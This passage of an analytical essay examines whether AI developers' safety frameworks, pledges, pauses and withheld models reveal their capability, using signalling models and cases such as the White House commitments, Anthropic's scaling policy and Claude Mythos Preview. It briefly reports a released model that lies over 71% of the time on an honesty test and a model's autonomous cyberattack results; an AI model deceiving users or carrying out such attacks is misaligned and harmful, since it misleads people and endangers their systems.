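| Gives up against a strong developer, competes harder with a weak one | 100 and 60 | 130 and 50 | 80 and 90 | Types revealed |
| Speeds up against a strong developer, relaxes against a weak one | 100 and 60 | 70 and 70 | 80 and 70 | Types hidden |

Investors who cannot tell strong developers from weak ones will pay too little for the strong and too much for the weak. These errors cancel out on average, so only the rival's response changes average profit. If learning of a developer's strength would make the rival speed up, strong developers may not reveal it, even though investors would reward them for doing so.

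Their result is about how firms raise money, and a safety commitment may have other advantages and disadvantages. But the same problem arises whenever rivals can see the commitment. A developer can often avoid it by showing investors its unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement. A developer that makes a public commitment instead may want to impress people it can't brief privately, such as customers and future recruits, or it may not be trying to show its capability at all.

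Regulators create a similar conflict. Spiegel and Spulber (1997), in *Capital structure with countervailing incentives*, consider a regulated firm that wants investors to think it is valuable but wants the regulator to think its costs are high and so allow higher prices. When the firm's investment is large, high-cost and low-cost firms choose the same mix of debt and shares, so the mix doesn't reveal their costs. When the investment is small or medium-sized, they may choose different mixes.

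An AI developer may likewise want investors to think its next model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. It also makes very large investments, although regulators do not set most AI developers' prices. If strong and weak developers deal with the conflict by adopting the same vague commitment, neither audience can use it to tell them apart.

### Strong developers that send no signal

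The strongest developers may also stay silent because they do not need to signal. In *Too Cool for School?* (2002), Feltovich, Harbaugh and To called this countersignalling and showed that it can happen when outsiders have some other, imperfect information about a sender. Middling senders signal to distinguish themselves from weak ones, while strong senders rely on the other information to do that and distinguish themselves from middling ones by not signalling.

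Suppose there are equal numbers of weak, middling and strong developers, and outsiders who can tell them apart value them at 0, 6 and 10. A delay reduces a weak developer's payoff by 7, a middling one's by 2 and a strong one's by 1. An outside evaluator publishes a favourable or unfavourable report on each developer. Strong developers always get a favourable report, middling ones get one 30% of the time, and weak ones never do.

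In one equilibrium, only middling developers delay, so outsiders assume that any developer that delays is middling. They assume that a developer that doesn't delay is strong if its report is favourable and weak if it isn't.

| Developer | Payoff if it delays | Payoff if it does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6 − 7 = −1 | 0 |
| Middling | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30% of 10 = 3 |
| Strong | 6 − 1 = 5 | 10 |

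Delaying harms a strong developer less than any other, but a strong developer would still lose by it because outsiders would mistake it for a middling one. This is possible only because of the report. Without the report, single crossing (the condition that delay harms stronger developers less) would mean that a stronger developer never delays less than a weaker one.

The result depends on the report being fairly accurate. If strong developers got a favourable report only half the time, a silent developer with an unfavourable one would have a one in three chance of being strong, and outsiders would value it at 3.3. A middling developer could then expect 5.3 by staying silent and only 4 by delaying, so it would no longer delay, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To also tested their theory in a laboratory and found that people can learn to countersignal.

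For AI developers, benchmark scores and outside evaluations may serve the same purpose as the report. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every developer without a safety commitment is weak, and they need to consider what else they know about each one.

A leader may also refuse a commitment because it would lose the most by signing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by the winner to donate some or all of its enormous profits to good causes. The promise takes effect only if every developer signs. Developers then have less to gain by winning, so they take more care.

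Suppose enmity is 0.5 and all the developers promise to donate everything, an outcome each values at 0.6 if the AI works. They no longer care who wins, so they choose complete safety and each gets 0.6. A leader that is 0.1 ahead would have got 0.2 without the promise, so it gains by promising. A leader that is 0.5 ahead could have had complete safety and a payoff of 1 anyway, so it loses 0.4. The follower gains in both cases, because it would otherwise have got at most 0.5.

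With these numbers, a leader signs only if it is less than 0.3 ahead, so a refusal would be evidence of a long lead. A developer might also refuse because it puts little value on the good causes. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such pledges would signal developers' capabilities if those capabilities were private, but they leave this case for later research.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

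A leader that discovers a danger may want to warn its rivals, who can also learn something from the warning about what the leader's models can do. But the rivals have reason to suspect the leader of exaggerating to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this problem with two competing AI developers. Each has a private system for detecting danger and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

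Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leader's new model reveals a serious danger. A leader that finds one always warns its rival, but 30% of leaders that find nothing issue a false warning. A warning then has about a 45% chance of being true. Suppose also that a safety project would cost the rival 5 and, if the danger is real, prevent a loss of 10. The rival needs to be at least 50% sure of the danger to start the project, so it ignores the warning.

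Now suppose the rival may be able to check the evidence. A leader gains 5 from a false warning that works and loses 20 from one that the rival exposes. The leader will not issue false warnings if it expects the rival to expose at least 20% of them, and the rival can then believe every warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

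Reporting only the most alarming evidence can make a developer's warning less credible, even if all the evidence is genuine. If each test of a harmless model has a 5% chance of giving an alarming result by accident, a developer that runs 20 tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A rival that suspects the developer will report only the alarming results should give them little weight.

Developers who believe a warning may still not act on it. The model also includes a "hysteresis trap", in which developers set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race. For example, two developers might both be better off starting safety projects once the risk reaches 10%, but each might wait until it reaches 40% for fear of acting alone. If both see convincing evidence that the risk is 25%, neither acts.

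*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in a winner-takes-all race, a "warning shot" (a limited disaster that everybody can see) will change little unless it leads to new liability rules or otherwise changes what developers stand to gain, and that it could even speed the race up.

In Armstrong's model, a leader that is far ahead has room to be careful. But its rivals may be unable to verify its warnings, because they may have no AI model capable enough to reproduce its findings. Rivals that are almost level can check its warnings more easily, but a leader with such close rivals is under the most pressure to take less care. An independent evaluator with access to the leader's internal models could check a warning on behalf of rivals that can't, provided that they trust the evaluator and the leader lets it see the tests that found nothing as well as those that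 caused alarm.

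## How cheaply can rivals copy a safety commitment?

Suppose again that half of all developers are strong and that a reputation for strength is worth 10. All the strong developers publish a safety pledge, which costs them little, and outsiders assume that any developer without the pledge is weak. A weak developer won't copy the pledge if copying costs 10 or more, because it cannot gain more than 10. If copying costs 5 or less, every weak developer copies the pledge. Half of the developers with the pledge are then strong, so outsiders learn nothing from it, but it still earns each weak developer a reputation worth 5.

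If copying the pledge costs 7.5, weak developers copy it until its value falls to 7.5, which happens when a third of them have made it. Of 120 developers, all 60 strong ones and 20 of the 60 weak ones then make the pledge, so outsiders should be 75% sure that a developer with the pledge is strong.

| Cost of copying for a weak developer | Share of weak developers that copy | Chance that a developer with the pledge is strong |
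|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | None | 100% |
| 9 | One in nine | 90% |
| 7.5 | A third | 75% |
| 6 | Two thirds | 60% |
| 5 or less | All | 50% |

Strong developers also lose when copying gets cheaper. If copying costs 7.5, the pledge earns them a reputation worth 7.5 instead of 10. If it costs 5 or less, they get only 5, the same as if nobody had pledged. In the delayed-model example, a strong developer could respond by waiting longer, but it can't strengthen a pledge whose wording is fixed.

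### What copying costs

A developer that copies a pledge has to write it. After that, it can either comply or break the pledge and risk a penalty, and it will do whichever is cheaper. The cost of copying is therefore:

cost of writing + the smaller of the cost of complying and the expected penalty for breaking the pledge

The expected penalty for breaking a pledge depends on how likely the penalty is as well as how large it is. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses three conditions for accountability from earlier work by Bovens: others must be able to see what someone did, a competent body must be able to make them justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. For example, if outsiders notice 30% of breaches, the body confirms half of those, and the penalty is 20, a developer that breaks its pledge expects to lose 3. Rost compares six ways of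 governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design, though this is one analyst's judgement.

In the table, writing the pledge always costs 0.5.

| Situation | Cost of complying for a weak developer | Expected penalty for breaking the pledge | What a weak developer would do after pledging | Total cost of copying | Chance that a developer with the pledge is strong |
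|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 9 | 0 | Break it | 0.5 | 50% |
| Outsiders notice 30% of breaches | 9 | 3 | Break it | 3.5 | 50% |
| Outsiders notice 70% of breaches | 9 | 7 | Break it | 7.5 | 75% |
| A penalty of 20 is certain | 9 | 20 | Comply | 9.5 | 95% |
| A penalty of 20 is certain, but the pledge is easy to keep | 1 | 20 | Comply | 1.5 | 50% |

No penalty for breaking a pledge will make it informative if the pledge is easy to keep, because weak developers will keep it too. The promise to pause at a danger threshold was easy to keep in this sense, since its expected cost to the weak developer was only 1.

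### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and note that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. A developer can take most of the structure from a competitor's published text, so writing its own framework should take fairly little work.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies. In February 2025, xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. This suggests that a developer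 can announce a framework with almost no effort, even if writing a usable one takes some work.

As safety frameworks become more common, outsiders learn less when a developer has one and more when a developer lacks one. Suppose there are 20 developers, half of them strong. If eight of the strong and two of the weak have a framework, a developer with one has an 80% chance of being strong, and a developer without one has a 20% chance. If all ten strong developers and eight of the weak ones later have a framework, a developer with one has a 56% chance of being strong, only slightly above the 50% for all developers, and a developer that still refuses to publish one has no chance of being strong.

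Governments asked for frameworks at Seoul, and a developer may want one because it is worried about its own models, so the spread of frameworks doesn't prove that weak developers copied them to look strong. Outsiders still can't distinguish twelve developers by whether they have a framework, so they have to compare what each one promises and whether it keeps those promises.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

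In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had followed through. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

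The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%.

All 16 companies had made the same promises, so outsiders could not tell from the signatures alone which companies were more capable. The scores might have helped a little, because the six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes several leading developers. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

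However, outsiders already knew from these companies' products that most of them were highly capable. Large companies can also afford more staff to document their practices, and the forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were closer to what the first seven were already doing. If so, the first seven gave up less by signing.

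Some companies kept a promise without having to do anything. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, the highest for any commitment, but half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images. The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so a company that never built one had nothing to comply with. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which made it harder for a weak developer to sign without taking on any obligation.

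The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company may have had good security and kept the details secret for good reason, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing is keeping its promise. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments be more specific and require companies to publish what they did to meet them. This would make copying a commitment riskier, because outsiders would be more likely to notice a breach.

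### Alleged breaches and the replies

Gallagher describes three cases in which a developer seems to have broken its own framework.

| Developer | What its framework required | What happened | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK | In August 2025, a week after publishing this rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the rule did not apply |
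| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with "High" cybersecurity capability | In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in that category, and conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods |
| Google | New safety evaluations after a material increase in performance | In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and Google had also done additional ones |

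Not everyone accepted these replies. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that OpenAI's wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure whether a model could work autonomously for long periods, so outsiders could hardly check whether its exception applied. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, and Gallagher infers, but does not prove, that the update already ran on the new model.

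In all three cases outsiders noticed the problem, and the developer replied that it had not broken the rule. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. If there is almost no chance of an authoritative ruling, a developer can expect little penalty beyond some bad publicity. A weak developer that saw these cases would have little reason to fear copying a framework it did not intend to follow.

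The cases also show that breaking a safety commitment is poor evidence of low technical capability. OpenAI and Google are among the most capable developers, and a developer with a better model may be more tempted to release it early.

### Could Anthropic always change its mind?

The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 had always had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that the first version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

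Some outsiders still thought the pledge was firm. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. A critic in the same discussion argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who wrote the post, replies that his earlier writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses.

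A developer may be able to revise its pledge instead of complying with it or breaking it. Suppose a weak developer loses 0.5 by writing the pledge and 2 in bad publicity by revising it. It then loses at most 2.5 by copying the pledge, however harsh the penalty for breaking it. Outsiders who overlook the option to revise will treat the pledge as stronger evidence of capability than it is. They may think a weak developer would lose 10 by copying it and conclude that any developer with the pledge must be strong, when every weak developer can bear the actual loss.

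Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since September 2023, five between February and July 2026. Many were minor, and some added outside oversight. The board must approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. Promising a year's notice before weakening the policy would make such a change more burdensome, because the old rules would still bind the company for that year.

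### Would a pause reveal a lead?

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

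Under the July 2026 version, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. A pause under this clause would be evidence of both an extraordinary model and a lead, as in the earlier example of a lead clause.

But the policy allows other pauses. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for that model's safety, Anthropic must delay its own model until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Such a pause would suggest that Anthropic was level with its competitors on capability but behind them on safety. Since April 2026, the policy has also said that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and it now says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

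Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic has such a lead. If it does, it has a 20% chance of pausing under the lead clause within a year. Whether or not it has a lead, it has a separate 10% chance of pausing for another reason. A pause is then 28% likely if it has the lead and 10% likely if it doesn't, so outsiders who see a pause should raise their estimate that it has the lead from 50% to 74%. A pause would make them certain only if Anthropic never paused for any other reason.

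Anthropic could say which clause applied, but its explanation would not be conclusive, because it would rather have investors believe that it was ahead of its competitors than that its safeguards were worse than theirs. An external reviewer might be more convincing. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and external reviewers who examine them may publish their concerns as long as they don't reveal trade secrets.

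The end of a pause under the lead clause would also be ambiguous, because Anthropic might have either made the model safe or lost its lead. If it resumed work without publishing a new safety argument, outsiders would have some reason to suspect that a competitor had caught up.

### A promise to copy others

Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and it could introduce it at the same cost or less. Williams and Freund welcome this clause and encourage other companies to adopt it, because it could lead developers to compete on safety.

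If every developer adopted the cheap safeguards, the public would be safer, but outsiders could no longer use those safeguards to tell developers apart. Developers would then differ mostly in the safeguards that are harder or more expensive for some of them than for others. These are the most likely to reveal something about a developer, though they may reveal its safety skill or wealth rather than its capability.

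### Pledges that others matched at once

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

The speed of the response shows that announcing such a pledge takes little effort. Carrying it out may be harder, because the company has to give outsiders access to its staff and unreleased models, and they may find things it would rather keep private. A weak developer has particular reason to worry, because an evaluator inside the company could discover that its best models are mediocre. If evaluators are allowed to publish what they find about capability, weak developers may avoid the pledge or fail to carry it out.

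OpenAI's response also doesn't show whether copying Anthropic is practical for weak developers, because outsiders already considered OpenAI one of the strongest. If only strong developers matched the pledge, it could still distinguish them from weak ones, though not Anthropic from OpenAI. Outsiders will learn more by watching which developers let evaluators in, how much access the evaluators get and what they may publish.

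On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

When six companies sign the same accord on the same day, their signatures do not help outsiders tell them apart. The signatures may not distinguish them from other companies either, because the White House presumably invited companies it already considered important, and a company that did not sign may not have been invited. The accord could become more informative if the auditors publish findings on each company, because some companies would probably find it harder than others to get a good report.

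### Punishing only those who promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers who break a promise face a penalty. As in the earlier laboratory race, each of two developers moves 1 step per round if it works safely and 1.5 if it works unsafely. Safe work also costs 1 per round. The winner gets a large prize, but a winner that has worked unsafely may lose everything in a disaster.

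With these speeds, when the chance of disaster is above about 33%, both developers would be better off if both worked safely. But competition tends to make them work unsafely unless the chance is above about 78%. A promise might help between these two levels.

Before the race, the developers can promise each other to work safely. A developer that keeps the promise can punish one that breaks it by slowing it down by 1 step per round. If punishing also slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round, the punisher moves 0.7 steps and the cheater only 0.5, so a cheater that would otherwise have won now loses. If punishing slows the punisher by a full step, the punisher stops moving and the cheater wins. Han and colleagues find that when punishment is this inefficient, some developers may make the promise and break it.

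The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, although a weaker penalty is less effective when the risk is between the two levels. In either case, nobody punishes a developer that never made the promise, so a developer that wants to take risks can do so openly instead of pretending to be safe. The penalty discourages developers from copying a promise they don't intend to keep, but not from staying silent, so outsiders can learn something from which developers promise. Like a state that ties its hands, a developer is penalized only if it breaks its word.

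A developer that makes no safety promise could still be either reckless or very cautious, so outsiders need to be careful about what they infer. Han and colleagues find that when the risk of disaster is low, most developers make no promise and work unsafely. At intermediate levels of risk, most promise to work safely, keep their promise and punish those who break theirs. When the risk is high, most work safely without promising anything, because they already have enough reason to.

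All developers in this model have the same capability, so a promise reveals only how they will behave. With a penalty, a promise could also reveal capability if weak developers found it harder to keep, as in the fourth row of the earlier table. Otherwise, the penalty only ensures that both strong and weak developers do what they said.

### What happens when the law requires a pledge

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. If the fine for not publishing one is greater than the cost of writing it, strong and weak developers both publish. Outsiders who started with a 50% belief that a developer was strong should still have a 50% belief after seeing its framework. A legal duty may make developers safer, but it removes the choice from which outsiders could have learned something. (Members of the chemical industry's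 Responsible Care programme had little choice either, since their trade association required them to join.)

A developer can still promise more than the law requires, and the extra promise is more credible if it is legally enforceable. For example, a developer could submit a demanding voluntary policy as its legal framework. It would then face a fine for breaking any part of the policy, which would make this a stronger signal than publishing the same policy on its website.

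Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It is much less detailed than Anthropic's voluntary policy, and it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to cover "every obligation we face". This is a reasonable explanation, but keeping the two documents separate also leaves Anthropic free to revise its most demanding promises without legal consequences.

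The fines are also small. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher contrasts with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. If a better reputation raised that valuation by 0.1%, the increase would be $730 million, equal to the maximum fines for 730 violations.

Independent audits would make it more likely that someone notices a breach. But Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Stricter checks do not make a commitment harder to copy if weak developers can easily comply with it.

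### When AI can write the policy

AI tools make some of this copying cheaper. Suppose a weak developer used to spend 3 on writing a convincing safety policy and faced an expected penalty of 4.5 for breaking it. Copying then cost 7.5, so a third of weak developers did it. If an AI model can draft the policy for 0.5, copying costs only 5 and all of them do it. Outsiders then think a developer with such a policy has a 50% chance of being strong, down from 75%, although nobody's capability has changed and the penalty is the same.

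*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how this can happen with job applicants. In its model, applicants can write an application by hand or pay for AI assistance, and the employer sees only the result. Less able applicants save more effort by using AI, and over some range they can improve their applications more easily than able applicants who still write by hand. A slightly better application is then no longer good evidence of ability, and an able applicant might have to write a far better one to stand out. If that isn't worth the effort, able and less able applicants may submit equally good applications.

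Cheaper imitation does not always lead to pooling. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) study workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. They find there is always an equilibrium in which employers can still tell workers apart, but purchases by less able workers raise the standard that more able workers must meet. As AI output becomes nearly free, the advantage of meeting that standard disappears, leaving more able workers no better off than the least able. They also cite evidence from a hiring platform where, after an AI writing tool arrived, the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories.

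AI developers may differ from job applicants because a strong developer can use its better AI models for its own safety work. If this makes real testing and monitoring much cheaper for the strong developer, AI could widen the gap between strong and weak developers in the cost of complying with a safety policy, while narrowing the gap in the cost of writing one. Outsiders would then have more reason to look at safety results and less to look at policy documents.

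Vaccari also considers evidence that AI is less able to fake, such as a supervised work trial. For a developer, the closest equivalent is giving outside evaluators time to examine its unreleased models. Suppose each day of evaluation costs a weak developer 1, because it has to work hard to make its models look good, and costs a strong developer 0.2. Each page of a safety policy costs the weak developer 1.25 and the strong one 1, now that AI can help write it. A reputation for strength is again worth 10.

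| Days of evaluation available | Pages a strong developer must also write to deter copying | Cost to the strong developer | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A strong developer can prove its strength without writing anything if ten days are available, but with fewer it uses them all and relies on writing for the rest of the proof. Vaccari finds that complete pooling can survive only if everyone provides as much of this harder evidence as possible, because otherwise an able applicant could stand out by providing slightly more. Making more of this evidence available can therefore end complete pooling, although some less able applicants may still copy the able ones.

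There seem to be few outside evaluators of AI developers. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued in early 2026 that it could not have its Risk Reports reviewed more widely because there were no well-established organisations to review them. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

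## What have withheld models and declared danger thresholds told outsiders?

A weak developer could announce that its best model was too dangerous to release, and it would lose few sales by withholding a model that few people would have bought. It would find it much harder to impress an outside evaluator who spent ten days with the model. When a developer withholds a model, outsiders therefore have good reason to look at what evidence it publishes at the same time and how much of that evidence they can check.

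### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version at first, citing the danger that people would use the full model for disinformation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this staged release as the standard example of using time as a policy tool.

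OpenAI lost little by the delay because it had no products to sell at the time. A laboratory with a much worse model could have waited and lost just as little. But outsiders could try the smaller versions and read OpenAI's description of its method. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model. Wired reported that they had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

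Their copy, built from the published recipe, wrote about as well as OpenAI had said GPT-2 did, which supported OpenAI's claim about its capability. It also showed that two people with a modest budget could catch up in six months. Outsiders could therefore correctly infer from the delay that the model was unusually good, but not that OpenAI had a long lead. There was less support for the warning about danger. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

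### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a version of its Claude model by the summer of 2022 but did not release one until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the delay as a signal of intent. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid a rush in which developers cut corners. The report classifies the delay as an instalment cost, like the upkeep of a military base.

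Outsiders learned little about capability from Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude, because most heard about it only afterwards, when they could test Claude themselves. The delay was also poor evidence that Anthropic had a lead, since OpenAI was holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, at the same time. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022.

Some observers inferred from the delay that Anthropic had a policy of never releasing models that advanced the frontier. They were surprised in 2024 when it advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals.

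### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes Anthropic's claims about the model. According to Anthropic, the model found "thousands" of high-severity flaws in popular operating systems, browsers and other software during a month of tests, without human help. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on security tasks, and attributed the model's skills to training in coding, reasoning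 and autonomous work.

Only members of a programme called Project Glasswing could use the model. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations. Their task was to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. At the model's list price, the credits would buy 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. The credits cost Anthropic only the price of the computing plus whatever members would otherwise have paid. Anthropic may have lost more by giving up public sales, but that depends on its spare computing capacity, which outsiders did not know.

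The restriction could have been more useful to a developer with a long lead. Commey's model gives the probability that a typical chosen defender finishes its repairs before attackers get a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers get a substitute (by theft, distillation or a competitor's release, for example), and τ is the length of the restriction in years. The table uses Commey's illustrative value of 2.5 a year for μ.

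| Average time until attackers get a substitute | Chance of success with two months' restriction | Chance of success with one year's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| About a year (λ = 0.95) | 32% | 70% |
| Three months (λ = 4) | 25% | 38% |

A developer that cares about preventing attacks has more reason to withhold a model for a year if its rivals are far behind. If it withholds the model for only two months, the difference is just 7 percentage points. Mythos became more widely available after about two months, so the restriction was at best weak evidence of a long lead.

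### What critics and testers found

At the time of the announcement, 99% of the flaws were still open to attack, so Anthropic could not safely publish their details. It also had not said how many of the flaws had been validated. If there were 3,000 flaws, outsiders could examine about 30.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that one test was much easier than a real attack because the testers had turned off sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He added that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still thought it proved that regulation and technical defences needed work.

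Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 such flaws found by its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called this solid incremental progress, but it sounds much more impressive as a drop in the failure rate of about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

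The most damaging criticism came from an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, who gave eight existing models code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had advertised. All eight found it. Newport also cites a similar report by the head of Hugging Face, but a reader's comment under his article says this was the same experiment. The comment quotes a caveat from Fort's company, AISLE, that the models had received the faulty function directly, often with hints, so their results were an upper limit on what they could do if they had to search a whole codebase.

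Fort's experiment showed that small models could recognise the flaw, but not that they could have discovered it at a reasonable cost. Suppose a small model flags 90% of faulty functions but also 5% of sound ones. In a program with 10,000 functions and one flaw, it will probably find the flaw, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms that somebody has to check.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model that month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. These results were better evidence of the model's capability than the restriction was. They supported a moderate version of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos was more capable than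 earlier models at cyberattacks, but nobody outside the company had shown that it could bring down a power grid.

### Was it marketing?

In June, Anthropic made a Mythos model available to paying customers with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this the last step in a routine of "scare, hype, release". He noted that several people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now worked at Anthropic, and that the company's valuation had risen after the Mythos announcement.

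The *Security Worries* article agrees that the restriction had elements of a publicity stunt, but says the caution might be justified. It also points out that a company whose model outperforms its competitors' has little to lose by creating interest while it prepares a commercial release. That is a good reason to suspect a commercial motive, but it also implies that a developer without a lead would have had more to lose from the same restriction.

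In Anthropic's defence, Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, so releasing the model later with safeguards fit the plan. The timing doesn't show whether defenders had finished their work or Anthropic had grown impatient to sell the model. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which is highly critical of the company, concedes that a timeline can't prove intent.

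The restriction could still reveal something about capability if the motive was marketing, just as expensive advertising can reveal a good product even though the seller does it for profit. The more serious objection is that a developer with an ordinary model might have made the same announcement and received the same attention. To support the announcement, however, that developer would have needed to give software maintainers many serious flaws they didn't know about. It could have hired experts to find a few, but finding thousands that way would have been extremely expensive. Newport's advice to discount developers' claims until someone verifies them independently is therefore sensible, though it applies less to flaws that maintainers have confirmed and repaired.

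### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of danger under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

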